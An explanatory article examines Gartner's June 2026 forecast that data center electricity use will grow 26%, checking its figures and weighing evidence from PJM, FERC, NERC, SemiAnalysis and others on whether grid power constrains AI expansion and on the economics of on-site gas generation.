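# Gartner's 2026 claim that power security is the new battleground for scaling AI

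## What Gartner forecast and what its figures measure

Data centers house computers that store data and run software, and those that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) use unusually large amounts of electricity. In June 2026 the American research firm Gartner forecast that data centers worldwide would use 26% more electricity in 2026 than in 2025, and that servers built for AI would overtake conventional servers in 2027. Linglan Wang, the Gartner analyst quoted with the forecast, concluded that data center power security had become "the new battle ground for scaling and protecting margins" in AI. Gartner did not define power security, but a workable definition is assured access to enough electricity by a known date, at a predictable price and with the reliability a data center needs.

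Gartner (2026) published the forecast on 10 June in a press release titled *Gartner Says Data Center Electricity Consumption to Grow 26% in 2026*. The news agency IANS reported it the same day in *Data center electricity demand to grow nearly 26 pc globally in 2026*, and TechRadar covered it on 15 June in *Report claims power demands may halt AI data center advances soon* (Amir, 2026). People often mistakenly call it a July forecast, probably because Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than all conventional data center hardware* (9 July) and TechRadar's *The new battle ground for scaling and protecting margins* (10 July) brought the month-old numbers to a wider audience.

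The release is a short extract from a longer document, which the Australian version, dated 11 June, names as *Forecast: Data Centre Power Capacity and Consumption, Worldwide, 2024-2030, 1Q26* (Gartner, 2026). Gartner sells such reports to clients and usually gives the public only a summary. For example, the public part of *Forecast Analysis*, a Gartner study of the AI server market, is a two-sentence abstract (O'Connell, 2025). Outsiders therefore have Gartner's headline numbers on electricity without the definitions and methods behind them, which causes several of the difficulties discussed below.

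### How electricity reaches a data center

Power plants feed electricity into high-voltage transmission lines. Transformers at substations lower the voltage, and local lines carry the power to the customer's meter. The plants, lines and substations together make up the grid, whose operators must keep supply and demand balanced at every moment. A new data center needs a grid connection, which requires engineering studies, new equipment and an agreement with the utility or grid operator. Some companies also build generators on their own side of the meter, which is called on-site generation.

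Servers use about 60% of the electricity in modern data centers on average, according to *Energy demand from AI* (2025) by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. Storage systems use about 5% and networking equipment up to 5%. Cooling takes from about 7% in an efficient site run by a large cloud company to over 30% in a less efficient corporate one. Batteries and backup generators are kept for outages and seldom run.

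Two kinds of company matter most as buyers. Hyperscalers, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, run very large cloud data centers. They negotiate directly with utilities and power producers, and they have a lot of money to spend. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) puts the capital spending of the largest technology companies at more than $400 billion in 2025 and expects a further 75% rise in 2026. AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train and sell AI models and often rent the computers to do so. A developer that rents pays for electricity as part of the rental price, and its power security depends partly on contracts signed by the company it rents from. The groups overlap, since Google and Meta also develop models.

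### The forecast in terawatt-hours

Gartner's table covers three years and divides electricity use by type of equipment. The unit is the terawatt-hour (TWh), a billion kilowatt-hours.

| Electricity use worldwide (TWh) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional servers | 193 | 195 | 200 |
| AI-optimized servers | 95 | 175 | 258 |
| Cooling and other infrastructure | 159 | 195 | 243 |
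| All data centers | 447 | 565 | 702 |

(The 2027 column adds up to 701 because Gartner rounded the entries.)

Gartner forecasts that data center electricity use will rise by 255 TWh between 2025 and 2027. AI-optimized servers account for 163 TWh of that increase, cooling and other infrastructure for 84 TWh, and conventional servers for only 7 TWh. The AI-optimized servers' share of all data center electricity rises from 21% in 2025 to 31% in 2026 and 37% in 2027. For 2030 Gartner gave only a total, "over 1,200TWh", which is above the 980 TWh that Gartner (2025) had forecast the previous November.

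Gartner did not define "AI-optimized server" in the June release. For a neighboring category, rented AI computing, Gartner (2025) listed graphics processing units (GPUs), application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs) and other AI accelerators, which are chips that do the arithmetic of AI much faster than a general-purpose processor can. The servers in the table are presumably built around the same chips. If so, the table sorts electricity by hardware rather than by use, and the AI row leaves out AI work that runs on conventional servers but includes scientific computing that runs on accelerators. The AI row also leaves out the electricity that cools the AI servers, which Gartner put in the third row with the cooling for everything else. The table gives no total for the electricity used for AI, including cooling, and that total is probably higher than the figure in the AI row.

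### Gigawatts and terawatt-hours

In addition to its terawatt-hour figures, Gartner put "power demand" at 104 gigawatts (GW) in 2025, 132 GW in 2026 and 290 GW in 2030. A gigawatt measures the rate at which electricity flows. One gigawatt is enough for about a million American homes, according to the rule of thumb in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). A terawatt-hour (TWh) measures the total energy used over a period. A site that draws one gigawatt continuously for a year (8,760 hours) uses 8.76 TWh.

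That makes it possible to check one series against the other. For 2026:

- 565 TWh is 565,000 gigawatt-hours.
- 565,000 gigawatt-hours ÷ 8,760 hours = 64.5 GW, the average draw over the year.
- 64.5 GW ÷ 132 GW = 49%.

By Gartner's figures, the world's data centers draw on average about half of their stated capacity in gigawatts. The same calculation gives 49% for 2025 and about 47% for 2030, if consumption in 2030 is taken as exactly 1,200 TWh. This steady ratio suggests that Gartner calculated consumption from capacity, or the reverse, by assuming a fixed utilization rate, though only the paid report could confirm it.

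A gap of this size is normal if the gigawatts describe capacity. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), a study from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, distinguishes two quantities that the industry calls capacity. Nameplate capacity is the computing load that a building's electrical systems can serve. Grid interconnection capacity is the maximum power that the owner requests from the utility, including power for cooling and a safety margin. Smith and colleagues report that data centers use an estimated 50% or so of their interconnection capacity, because operators need spare equipment for failures and maintenance. At that rate, their central forecast of 649 TWh for the United States in 2030 corresponds to 148 GW. The ratio between Gartner's figures is almost the same, which is some evidence that its gigawatts measure something like interconnection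 capacity.

Timing adds to the gap between capacity and use. The IEA points out that owners fill a new building with servers in stages and often ask for a larger grid connection than they need at first. A fast-growing industry therefore always has much capacity that is not yet fully used. Gartner also did not state the date to which its 132 GW figure applies. If it is the level at the end of 2026, and 104 GW is the level a year earlier, average capacity during the year was nearer 118 GW and the rate of use nearer 55%.

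Gartner also did not state whether "power demand" means nameplate capacity, requested grid capacity or the highest draw that the sites actually reach. These can differ widely. In the conference talk *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, which covered an earlier edition of the Berkeley work, Smith (2025) warned that nameplate capacity does not necessarily correspond to peak load or to any figure that could be used to estimate consumption. Tom's Hardware interpreted the gigawatts as peak capacity still to be built, permitted and connected, but that fits badly with the 104 GW for 2025, a year that was over when Gartner published.

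Other forecasters' numbers show how much the figures depend on definitions. ABI Research, a market research firm, puts the active capacity of the world's data centers at 24.4 GW in 2025, less than a quarter of Gartner's figure for the same year. ABI must be counting a narrower set of sites or a narrower kind of capacity, because 24.4 GW running at full power all year would use only 214 TWh, and Gartner puts data centers' consumption at 447 TWh. S&P Global (2026) specified that its May forecast for the United States covers computing equipment, cooling and lighting, and includes cryptocurrency mining. Smith and colleagues exclude cryptocurrency. Gartner does not specify in its release whether its figures include it.

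Treating 290 GW as the steady draw of data centers in 2030 would wrongly imply consumption of 2,540 TWh a year, more than twice what Gartner forecast. Annual consumption determines the fuel burned and most of the energy bill. Capacity matters more for planning lines, substations and plants, because the grid has to meet demand in the highest hour as well as the average one. Even so, Smith and colleagues caution that the generating capacity a region must add does not equal the gigawatts that data center owners request.

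### What the July headlines got wrong

The 2027 crossover is only between two rows of the table, AI-optimized servers at 258 TWh and conventional servers at 200 TWh. Tom's Hardware described this correctly in its article, but said in the headline that AI servers would overtake "all conventional data center hardware combined". TechRadar, which credited Tom's Hardware as its source, went further and compared AI servers with "every conventional data center".

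A conventional data center contains cooling and other equipment besides its servers, but Gartner did not divide the 243 TWh for cooling and other infrastructure between AI and conventional servers. A rough division in proportion to each kind's own electricity use gives conventional servers 106 TWh of it. That brings the conventional total to 306 TWh, above the AI servers' 258. The headlines would be correct only if conventional servers needed less than about 24% of the cooling and other infrastructure. That seems unlikely, because the least efficient cooling tends to be in older corporate sites, which mostly run conventional machines. Adding cooling and other infrastructure to both sides would put AI ahead again in 2027, at 395 TWh to 306, but that is not the comparison in the headlines, and Gartner did not make it.

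TechRadar also wrote that AI data centers account for 36% of American data center electricity. Tom's Hardware instead gives 36% as the United States' share of the world total (204 of 565 TWh), and says dedicated AI data centers use about a third of the American amount (68 TWh). Neither figure is in Gartner's public release, nor is Tom's Hardware's remark that the forecast allows for parts shortages, delayed or cancelled projects and conflict involving Iran. These details may well come from the paid report or Gartner's press office, but they do not have the same standing as the published table.

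### The claims inside Wang's sentence

The sentence about the battle ground runs together several claims that could be true or false separately.

The first claim is that the availability of power already limits AI capacity. Gartner's own table is not enough to establish this. Electricity use by AI servers grows 84% in 2026, so if power is a limit, companies would have built even more with enough electricity, and Gartner gave no estimate of how much more. The yearly additions are similar, at 80 TWh in 2026 and 83 TWh in 2027, which could reflect a limit on power. But a limited supply of chips would produce the same pattern, and the IEA reports a shortage of the memory that AI chips need, which it expects to last at least until the end of 2027.

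Wang's second claim concerns scaling, the industry's word for adding computing capacity to train larger models and serve more customers. If power is a battleground for scaling, companies that secure it will grow faster than those that do not. This holds only if some companies are better than others at obtaining electricity and keep that advantage long enough to matter. A shortage that held back every company equally would slow the whole industry without changing the ranking.

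The claim about margins is the least supported. A profit margin is the share of revenue left after costs, and the release contains no electricity price, cost per server or revenue figure. Wang may have meant the power bill, or the cost of owning chips that sit idle until they are connected to power. Cheap electricity would lower the power bill, but it wouldn't prevent the cost of idle chips if it arrived two years late.

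Under the heading "Energy-Constrained Future", Gartner also predicted that with consumption above 1,200 TWh by 2030, grid supply will be insufficient for future data center construction, which will affect all data center users. Gartner gave no figure for how much electricity the grid could deliver in 2030, so readers cannot calculate the size of the shortage, and it did not indicate where the shortage would fall. The wording is also hard to reconcile with the number, because consumption includes only electricity that has been supplied. If data centers do consume 1,200 TWh in 2030, the grid and on-site generators together will have provided it. Gartner may have meant that the grid could not support construction beyond that level, which is the interpretation in both July articles and implies a shortage around the end of the decade. Or 1,200 TWh may be what data centers would use if the grid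 could keep up, which implies that actual consumption will fall short of the forecast.

The shortage Gartner describes is unlikely to be a worldwide shortage of electricity. The IEA forecasts that data centers will use 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of global electricity demand, so 1,200 TWh would be roughly 4%. "Grid supply" could instead refer to too few power plants in particular regions, full transmission lines or slow connections, which have different remedies. For the United States, S&P Global's *The AI Revolution's Power Problem* (2026) names grid connection as the primary constraint, ahead of generating capacity. If that is right, a finished data center could have to wait for power even in a region with spare generating capacity.

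Gartner advised making efficiency upgrades, securing access to the grid, and investing in high-efficiency cooling and in edge computing, which moves work from large central sites to smaller ones near the users. Wang addressed this advice to "infrastructure and operations leaders", the managers who run computing inside ordinary companies. Most of them are not competing in the AI race. Gartner forecast in May that AI spending would total $2.59 trillion for the year, with technology vendors and hyperscalers dominating the total (Gartner, 2026). The managers are more likely to face a power shortage as tenants and cloud customers, competing for space and electricity with companies that have far more to spend.

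## The case that electricity now limits AI growth

Data centers take less time to build than the power plants that supply them. Companies can have a gigawatt-scale data center ready to draw power within 12 to 18 months, according to PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026). PJM, which runs the largest electricity grid in the United States, estimates that a typical new power plant takes 44 months to develop, up from 24. If AI companies keep adding data centers faster than the power industry adds plants and lines, electricity will eventually limit how much computing they can run, however many chips they have bought.

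Gartner holds that AI capacity "is now constrained by power availability", in Wang's words. Gartner (2024) had predicted that a lack of power would constrain 40% of existing AI data centers by 2027, and that shortages would limit the growth of new ones from 2026. It also predicted that additional AI-optimized servers would need 500 TWh of electricity in 2027, but Gartner now expects all AI-optimized servers to use 258 TWh that year. Either Gartner overestimated demand in 2024 or a lack of power has held consumption down since, and its public figures don't show which.

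*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a 2025 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, makes the fullest argument. It calls electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. A constraint is binding if loosening it would raise output. CSIS's evidence is that developers care more about how soon a site can get power than about the price of power or access to land. For example, xAI, the AI developer founded by Elon Musk, rented mobile gas generators for its Memphis data center rather than wait for the grid, although they cost far more to run than a large power plant. CSIS called even access to advanced chips "a secondary concern", because hyperscalers could not get enough electricity for the chips they already had.

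Maryam Cope goes further in CSIS's *The Rise of "Watt's Law"*, arguing that "power supply, not silicon, now sets the upper bound" on how fast companies can deploy new AI computing. Cope uses "Watt's Law" for the rule of thumb that AI capability grows with available power multiplied by the efficiency of the whole computing system. This rule supports a weaker claim than the quoted one, since a company with a fixed supply of electricity could still grow by getting more computing out of each watt.

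Technology executives have said similar things. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg as saying that Meta would build bigger training clusters "if we could get the energy to do it". Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, said that "every data center in the future will be power-limited", and OpenAI's Sam Altman testified to Congress that the energy supply would determine how plentiful AI could become. The magazine gives no dates for these remarks. Huang and Altman were talking about the future, so only Zuckerberg described a company already building less than it wanted to.

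### From application to electricity

A developer starts by asking the local utility or grid operator for a connection of a given size. Some developers apply before they have a customer, or apply in several places for the same project. In October 2025, requests to connect data centers to the main Texas grid stood at 143.5 GW, while the grid's record demand was 85.9 GW, Works in Progress reports. Many of those projects will never be built. To weed those out and pay for the power plants the rest will need, utilities increasingly demand deposits, letters of credit or a commitment to pay for power whether or not the data center uses it. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centers, describes these demands.

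Engineers then simulate the grid at peak demand with the new site attached. If a line or transformer would overload, they estimate the cost of upgrading it, and the developer decides whether to continue. Developers who continue receive a design for the physical connection and a second quote. The utility begins the upgrades only after they sign an agreement. Applicants have withdrawn 72% of the requests made since 2000. When a developer drops out, the upgrades planned for its project may be cancelled, and the operator may have to redo the studies for others further back in the queue. In one extreme case, a restudy raised a wind farm's upgrade bill from $33.5 million to $99 million when the farm was already running.

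The best national statistics on waits for a grid connection cover power plants, which go through a similar process to data centers but in a separate queue. Works in Progress reports that developers who signed connection agreements in 2023 had waited a median of 34 months after their request. The median wait for the whole connection was 55 months that year, up from less than 20 months in 2005. These delays also hurt data centers, because they hold up the supply that new data centers need.

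Figures for data centers themselves are less systematic. In 2025, CSIS put the wait in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, at up to seven years. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say utilities commonly agree to deliver power by one date, for example 500 megawatts (MW) in 2027, and later move the date to 2029, usually because they cannot get the main transformers or high-voltage breakers (the switches that cut the current in a fault) any sooner. Many utilities pay no penalty for the delay, even where the developer has committed billions of dollars.

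Building new power plants is the slowest part. PJM reports that gas turbines and the transformers that connect plants to the grid used to take 18 months to obtain and now take nearly three to four years. CSIS estimated in 2025 that a gas plant whose equipment was ordered that year was unlikely to be running before 2030.

People who see power as the bottleneck disagree about what causes most of the delay. Works in Progress blames the queue to connect to the grid, which is first-come, first-served in most of the country, and argues that America has enough electricity but can't get it to the data centers. PJM contends that it has largely fixed its queue and that the delay now comes later. About 57 GW of plants have finished PJM's studies and have been offered or have signed a connection agreement, but many are not moving to construction. Since 2020, developers have cancelled about 24 GW of projects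 that had signed agreements, including 13.5 GW of gas. Permitting accounted for 29% of the changes to construction milestones that PJM recorded from 2023 to 2025. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues attribute 23% to supply chains over almost the same period.

PJM has an interest in this account, since critics blame its queue for the shortage. But PJM concedes part of their case in its own report. A plant due to open by June 2027 probably applied between 2015 and 2021, under the old rules, so the old queue helped cause the present shortage even if the new one works well. A faster queue still won't bring turbines or permits any sooner.

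### What federal regulators have done

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power markets. In June 2026 it found that the major grid operators' rules for connecting large customers appeared inadequate for data centers (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*). Its show-cause orders, issued on 18 June (Savalia, 2026, *What data center developers need to know about FERC's large load directives*), required the operators to justify their rules or propose better ones. Commissioner David LaCerte warned that if the operators failed to act, FERC would dictate the solutions, "not as a threat, but as a statement of duty" (Howland, 2026). The orders still fell short of what the Trump administration had wanted (Sorg and Paullin, 2026, *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*).

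PJM already had its own plan, which allowed it to curtail large customers that had not brought matching new generation. FERC rejected most of it in October because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). In November the grid operators filed their answers to the June orders. PJM now proposes to study large customers and power plants together in a one-year review, while other operators focused on flexible demand, customers that bring their own capacity, and cost transparency (Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). A one-year study would be much shorter than the waits of recent years, but it would speed up only the study stage, and PJM says most of the delay no longer arises there.

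### Accredited capacity and reserve margins

A finished grid connection is of limited use if there are too few power plants to meet peak demand. Planners therefore count each plant at its accredited capacity, which PJM (2026) describes as maximum output adjusted for how reliably the plant is likely to perform. CSIS, using PJM's factors, puts accredited capacity at 95% of maximum output for nuclear plants, 84% for coal, 78% for gas, 34% for onshore wind and 13% for solar. A 1,000 MW solar farm counts as 130 MW. Gas is rated below coal and nuclear because its fuel supply can fail in winter storms.

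The credit for another solar farm or battery falls as developers build more of them. Solar farms in a region all produce at roughly the same hours, so an extra one adds little in the evening or on a winter morning. Four-hour batteries cover short emergencies well, but once a grid has enough of them, the remaining risk is longer emergencies. This helps explain how the United States could add 172 GW of generating capacity after 2010, to reach 1,318 GW, and still be short. Most of the growth was in sources with low credit, while coal plants with high credit closed. CSIS roughly estimates that total effective capacity stagnated or even fell.

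Grid operators also keep more supply than they expect to need at peak demand, in case plants fail or the weather is worse than forecast. PJM targets a 20% reserve margin, which it calculates would limit shortages to about one day in ten years.

### The headroom sum for PJM

Headroom is accredited supply minus peak demand and required reserves. A positive number means there is room for new customers. The reserve margin is based on plants' maximum output, while supply is measured in accredited capacity, so PJM has to convert between the two. For the year that starts in June 2027, it adds 20% to the forecast peak and multiplies the result by 0.772, the average accreditation factor for all its resources (Langbein, 2025, *27/28 BRA Results*). Together, these steps multiply the peak by 0.926.

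PJM buys most of its capacity in an annual auction. Some utilities commit their own plants instead, so the total has to include those plants too.

| PJM, in MW | 2027/28 | 2028/29 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast peak demand | 164,579 | 165,954 |
| Multiplier for reserves and accreditation | 0.926 | 0.9401 |
| Required accredited capacity | 152,400 | 156,013 |
| Bought in the auction | 134,478 | 138,318 |
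| Committed by utilities outside the auction | 11,299 | 10,864 |
| Total accredited supply | 145,777 | 149,182 |
| Headroom | −6,623 | −6,831 |

The first column ends at the 6,623 MW shortage given in PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025). PJM's later figure of 6,517 MW is slightly smaller because it takes 106.5 MW off the requirement for customers who have agreed to use less when prices are high. The second column combines the requirement in PJM's *2028/2029 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026) with the results of the auction of July 2026. (Subtracting the raw peak from accredited supply would be a mistake. It would give a shortage of almost 19,000 MW for 2027/28 before counting any reserves.)

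The 2027/28 auction secured a reserve margin of 14.4%, against a target of 20%. The next auction secured 14.4% again, according to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). Including the utilities outside the auction raises the figures to 14.9% and 14.7%. The 2026/27 auction had still met the requirement, with 139 MW to spare, and the 2027/28 auction was the first to leave the whole PJM area short, the American Public Power Association reports.

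Higher bids would not have closed the gap in either auction. PJM caps the price, and for 2028/29 about 1,277 MW of the capacity on offer went unsold. Buying all of it would still have left PJM more than 5,500 MW short. The cap may have discouraged investment in earlier years, as PJM suspects. New plants and expansions contributed only 525 MW to the July auction. Most of the increase in supply came from more generous accreditation factors and from owners offering plants they had held back the year before.

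PJM had also used up its spare capacity. Owners closed about 54 GW of power plants in the region between 2011 and 2023, when demand was flat and the closures looked harmless. FERC Chairman Swett said the July results added to existing "alarm bells" (Howland (2026), in *PJM capacity auction results compound ‘alarm bells’*). PJM has since asked FERC to approve a special auction to fill the gap, and data center demand in its region is on course to grow by as much as 70 GW by 2038 (Howland (2026), in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*).

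These numbers are strong evidence that the region is short of power plants, but weaker evidence that electricity has stopped anyone from building AI data centers. PJM calculated the shortage by assuming that the large new customers it expects will connect. Falling below the target means thinner reserves and more risk, but PJM cautions that it doesn't necessarily mean failing to supply everyone. Whether the shortage delays data centers depends on how utilities and regulators respond. They could refuse new connections, accept a higher chance of blackouts, or require large customers to cut their use in emergencies.

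Local limits can be tighter than the regional ones. PJM found that its Dominion zone, which includes Northern Virginia's data centers, could not import enough capacity to meet projected needs in certain emergencies. PJM attributes lower import limits across its eastern areas mainly to delayed transmission upgrades, most of them in the Dominion zone.

### How far the shortage extends

The SemiAnalysis model does the same kind of calculation for the whole country. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues track 40,000 generating units and estimate when new plants will open, partly from satellite images of construction sites. They expect the United States to add about 15 GW of accredited capacity a year, rising above 20 GW by the end of the decade. They forecast less than 10 GW of new gas plants in each of 2026 and 2027. Solar and batteries will each add more than 20 GW a year at full output, but little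 of that counts as accredited capacity. In this model, national headroom is already close to zero and turns negative by 2027.

Against that supply, the model has 21 GW of new data centers opening in 2026 and 84 GW in 2030. The supply and data center figures aren't directly comparable, because data centers seldom draw all the power they are built for. Fifteen gigawatts of supply could cover 21 GW of data centers if the sites peaked at about 70% of their stated capacity, other demand didn't grow, and planners ignored reserves. No plausible adjustment of that kind closes the 2030 gap.

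SemiAnalysis sells these models. It promotes the energy model to investors and the energy industry as the best tool for judging companies' market positions, and a dramatic shortage helps sell it. The public article omits the region-by-region inputs, so outsiders can check the PJM part of the sum but not the national total. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues also expect a record build-out rather than an end to AI growth, with more than half of new data centers from 2028 running on on-site generation.

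The *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which monitors the grids of the United States and Canada, partly supports this case. It forecasts that summer peak demand will grow by 224 GW over the next ten years. The equivalent forecast was 55 GW in 2022, 80 GW in 2023 and 132 GW in 2024. According to Utility Dive, new data centers account for most of the projected increase, and PJM, Texas, the Midwestern grid operator MISO and parts of the Pacific Northwest face a high risk of insufficient reserves. NERC released the assessment on 29 January 2026 using projections from mid-2025 (POWER Magazine's *NERC Warns Long-Term Grid Reliability Risks Mounting from Surging Demand, Lagging Resources*). John Moura, who directs NERC's assessments, called it "not a prediction of failure but an early warning" (Switchgear Magazine).

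NERC's newer, short-range assessments are less alarming. Before the summer of 2026, NERC counted 58 GW of added summer capacity and four areas at risk, down from six in 2025, Utility Dive reported. None of the four was at high risk (Larson (2026), in *Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn’t Settled the Capacity Question*). The winter assessment of 18 November found demand rising in 21 of 23 regions, but NERC president Jim Robb said that "the resource outlook has improved" (Skinner, in *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter*). NERC's main worry for the winter was pipelines and transmission lines in extreme weather (Walton (2026), in *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements*). FERC's winter assessment, however, found that data center demand had left a smaller margin for error than the year before, despite more generation (The Times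 Leader's *Federal regulator warns electric grid at risk in winter cold* (2026)).

The 58 GW of new summer capacity is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's 15 GW a year. The season probably explains part of the difference. Solar panels that help a lot on summer afternoons supply almost nothing before sunrise in winter, and PJM expects its winter peaks to grow faster than its summer ones. Seasonal assessments also test whether the grid can serve the customers it will have in the coming months, while headroom is the capacity left to serve more.

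A calm season can therefore occur during a power bottleneck, and the bottleneck may even contribute to it, because a data center waiting for a grid connection draws no power from the grid. NERC reported in its summer assessment that interconnection problems were making data center demand hard to forecast. Larson cites analysts who consider the better outlook temporary because the data center load will return by 2030.

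The shortage also varies by region. New York's grid operator expects to be short only from 2033, by about 225 MW at first (Walton 2026, *New York state is short electric resources beginning 2033*). MISO's outlook has improved because planned plants are outpacing demand growth, according to a headline in Utility Dive's *Trendline on Reliability*. A developer that can choose its location has more options than you would expect from the PJM numbers. CSIS expected data center capacity to more than double in 29 states, partly because companies that train models were already looking for places where they could get power faster.

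### Whether something else runs out first

Skeptics can accept all of this and still doubt that electricity limits AI, since a data center also needs chips, memory, construction workers and money. If power is the tightest limit, chips should be sitting in storage for lack of electricity to run them, whereas a tighter limit on chips should leave finished buildings with power but no chips to install.

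Limited evidence suggests that chips have sat idle for lack of power. CSIS states that hyperscalers could not power their existing chips, but it doesn't name a company or give a quantity. xAI's Memphis site is better documented. Works in Progress reports that the site could draw only 8 MW from the grid when it opened in 2024, and that xAI installed 422 MW of gas turbines there. Most of the site would have stood idle without the turbines, but the case also shows that a company willing to pay enough could get around an inadequate grid connection.

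The memory shortage, which the IEA expects to last at least until the end of 2027, counts against this case. AI accelerators are useless without memory, so while the shortage lasts, extra electricity can't produce much more AI computing worldwide. CSIS called chips a secondary concern in 2025, but that ranking looks dated after the IEA's 2026 warning about memory. A count of powered buildings waiting for chips would help show which shortage limits AI more, but neither the IEA's warning nor the studies of power constraints provide one.

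Labor and finance are harder to separate from power, because they delay power plants as well as data centers. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues list workers, equipment costs, local opposition and financing among the reasons that plants open late, and some cancelled projects in PJM failed because their developers could not raise the money. Financial guarantees for grid power are also now large enough to be an obstacle. Switch, a data center operator, arranged a multi-billion-dollar credit facility in 2026 to back such commitments. Hyperscalers can afford these guarantees far more easily than smaller developers, so some companies are short of power partly because they are short of money.

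Chips and power can also limit growth at the same time, because a company can move chips to wherever it has power. If its Virginia site is late, it can send the chips to Texas, provided it has a powered building there. In 2026 and 2027, memory supply probably has more effect on how much AI computing the world adds, while electricity has more effect on where it goes and which projects are late. That would be consistent with a record build-out in the same years as long waits for power in Virginia. Power could matter more after 2027 if memory makers catch up, since data center construction is due to accelerate then. SemiAnalysis expects new gas plants to start coming online in larger numbers in 2028, but not nearly fast enough to keep up with that construction.

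## The case that companies can build around the grid

A data center can generate its own electricity. Its owner can install gas turbines, piston engines or fuel cells beside the building, connect them to a pipeline, and start computing while still waiting for a grid connection. If enough companies can do this, the grid shortage makes power for AI more expensive but doesn't limit how much is available.

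SemiAnalysis makes the fullest case for this view in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*. Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025) estimate that opening a 200 MW data center six months early brings in an extra $1 billion to $1.2 billion of revenue, which makes expensive power worth buying. Analysts at the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie also expect companies that can run reliably without firm grid service to expand faster than others.

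Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, reaches a similar conclusion in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) by adding up possible sources of power. It argues that getting power will delay American data centers by months, not years. It attributes the decades-long lack of growth in American power supply mainly to a lack of growth in demand. Chips cost about ten times as much as power in a leading AI data center, so a company that can afford the chips could pay three times the usual price for electricity. Epoch AI assumes that AI will need about 100 GW in the United States by 2030, and expects a combination of gas, solar and data centers that cut their use at peak times to meet that need.

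Gas may supply less power for AI than turbine makers' plans suggest. GE Vernova and Siemens plan to build more than 200 GW of turbines by 2030, but Epoch AI notes that American customers provide only 20% to 40% of the big manufacturers' revenue. The same share of 200 GW would be 40 to 80 GW for all American buyers combined, including utilities. AI companies would have to outbid other customers, as Epoch AI expects them to. Demand could also be much higher than 100 GW, since Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect 84 GW of new data centers in 2030 alone.

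### How an on-site plant serves a data center

Gas reaches the site by pipeline, and compressors raise its pressure if necessary. Turbines or engines burn it to drive generators, and transformers and switchgear carry the electricity to the building. Control systems must match the generators' output to the computers' demand from moment to moment, a task that thousands of plants share on the grid.

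In *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) describe several ways to combine such a plant with the grid. Some sites have no grid connection. Many more use their generators as "bridge power", running on them until the utility connects the site and then keeping them as backup. Others plan to use both the generators and the grid permanently. For example, a 1,000 MW data center might have 1,200 MW of generators and permission to draw 250 MW from the grid. It could normally supply itself, but if all the generators failed, it would have to shut down at least 750 MW of its load.

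In June 2026 the board of ERCOT, which runs the main Texas grid, approved rules for this last arrangement. A site that brings new generation can connect more load than the transmission lines could support if it accepts an enforced cap on what it takes from the grid.

### Equipment and costs

Large gas turbines are the most efficient choice. In a combined-cycle plant, the turbine's hot exhaust boils water, and the steam drives a second turbine. Small turbines usually lack the steam stage. Some, called aeroderivatives, are jet engines adapted for use on the ground, while industrial turbines are simpler machines designed for stationary use. Piston engines work like car engines but can be 14 meters long. Fuel cells make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it, and Bloom Energy has nearly all the data center orders for them.

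Most of the delivery times and prices below come from Pandey and colleagues and date from December 2025. The build time for large turbines comes from Epoch AI and dates from the same month. Efficiency is the share of the fuel's energy that becomes electricity.

| Equipment | Size of one unit | Delivery time | Cost per kW | Efficiency | Fuel cost per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large combined-cycle turbines | about 400 MW | 36–48 months from order to operation | no comparable figure | over 60% | $19 |
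| Aeroderivative turbines | 30–60 MW | 18–36 months | $1,700–2,000 | 33–40% | $29–34 |
| Industrial turbines | 5–50 MW | 12–36 months | $1,500–1,800 | 33–40% | $29–34 |
| Piston engines | 3–20 MW | 15–24 months | $1,700–2,000 | about 40% | $29 |
| Fuel cells | 0.3 MW | weeks to install once delivered | $3,000–4,000 | 49–57% | $20–24 |

The efficiency of small turbines is inferred from Pandey and colleagues' statement that combined-cycle plants are 50% to 80% more efficient. The figure for engines is inferred from a gas contract that Holbrook and colleagues consider large enough to run 750 MW of them. The fuel costs assume gas at $3.37 per million British thermal units (Btu), the 2026 average in the *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the American government's energy statistics agency.

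Fuel is less than half the cost of the electricity. Pandey and colleagues use the example of a 200 MW site with 286 MW of piston engines. At $1,850 per kilowatt, the engines cost $529 million. If the owner pays that off over 15 years at 10% interest and the site runs at full power throughout, the engines add about $40 per megawatt-hour. Fuel brings the total to about $70, before maintenance and pipeline charges. If the owner must recover the cost in five years because the grid connection will arrive by then, the total rises to about $110. Fuel cells would use less gas, but they cost roughly twice as much to buy, and their cells need replacing every five or six years.

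Delivery times have changed since December 2025. By September 2026, manufacturers had sold out of many gas turbines, and the earliest new delivery slots were after 2030, according to Holbrook and colleagues. Buyers in a hurry now pay extra to take over someone else's place in the queue. In one resale, the buyer paid 16% above the original price, or 46% above it including all costs.

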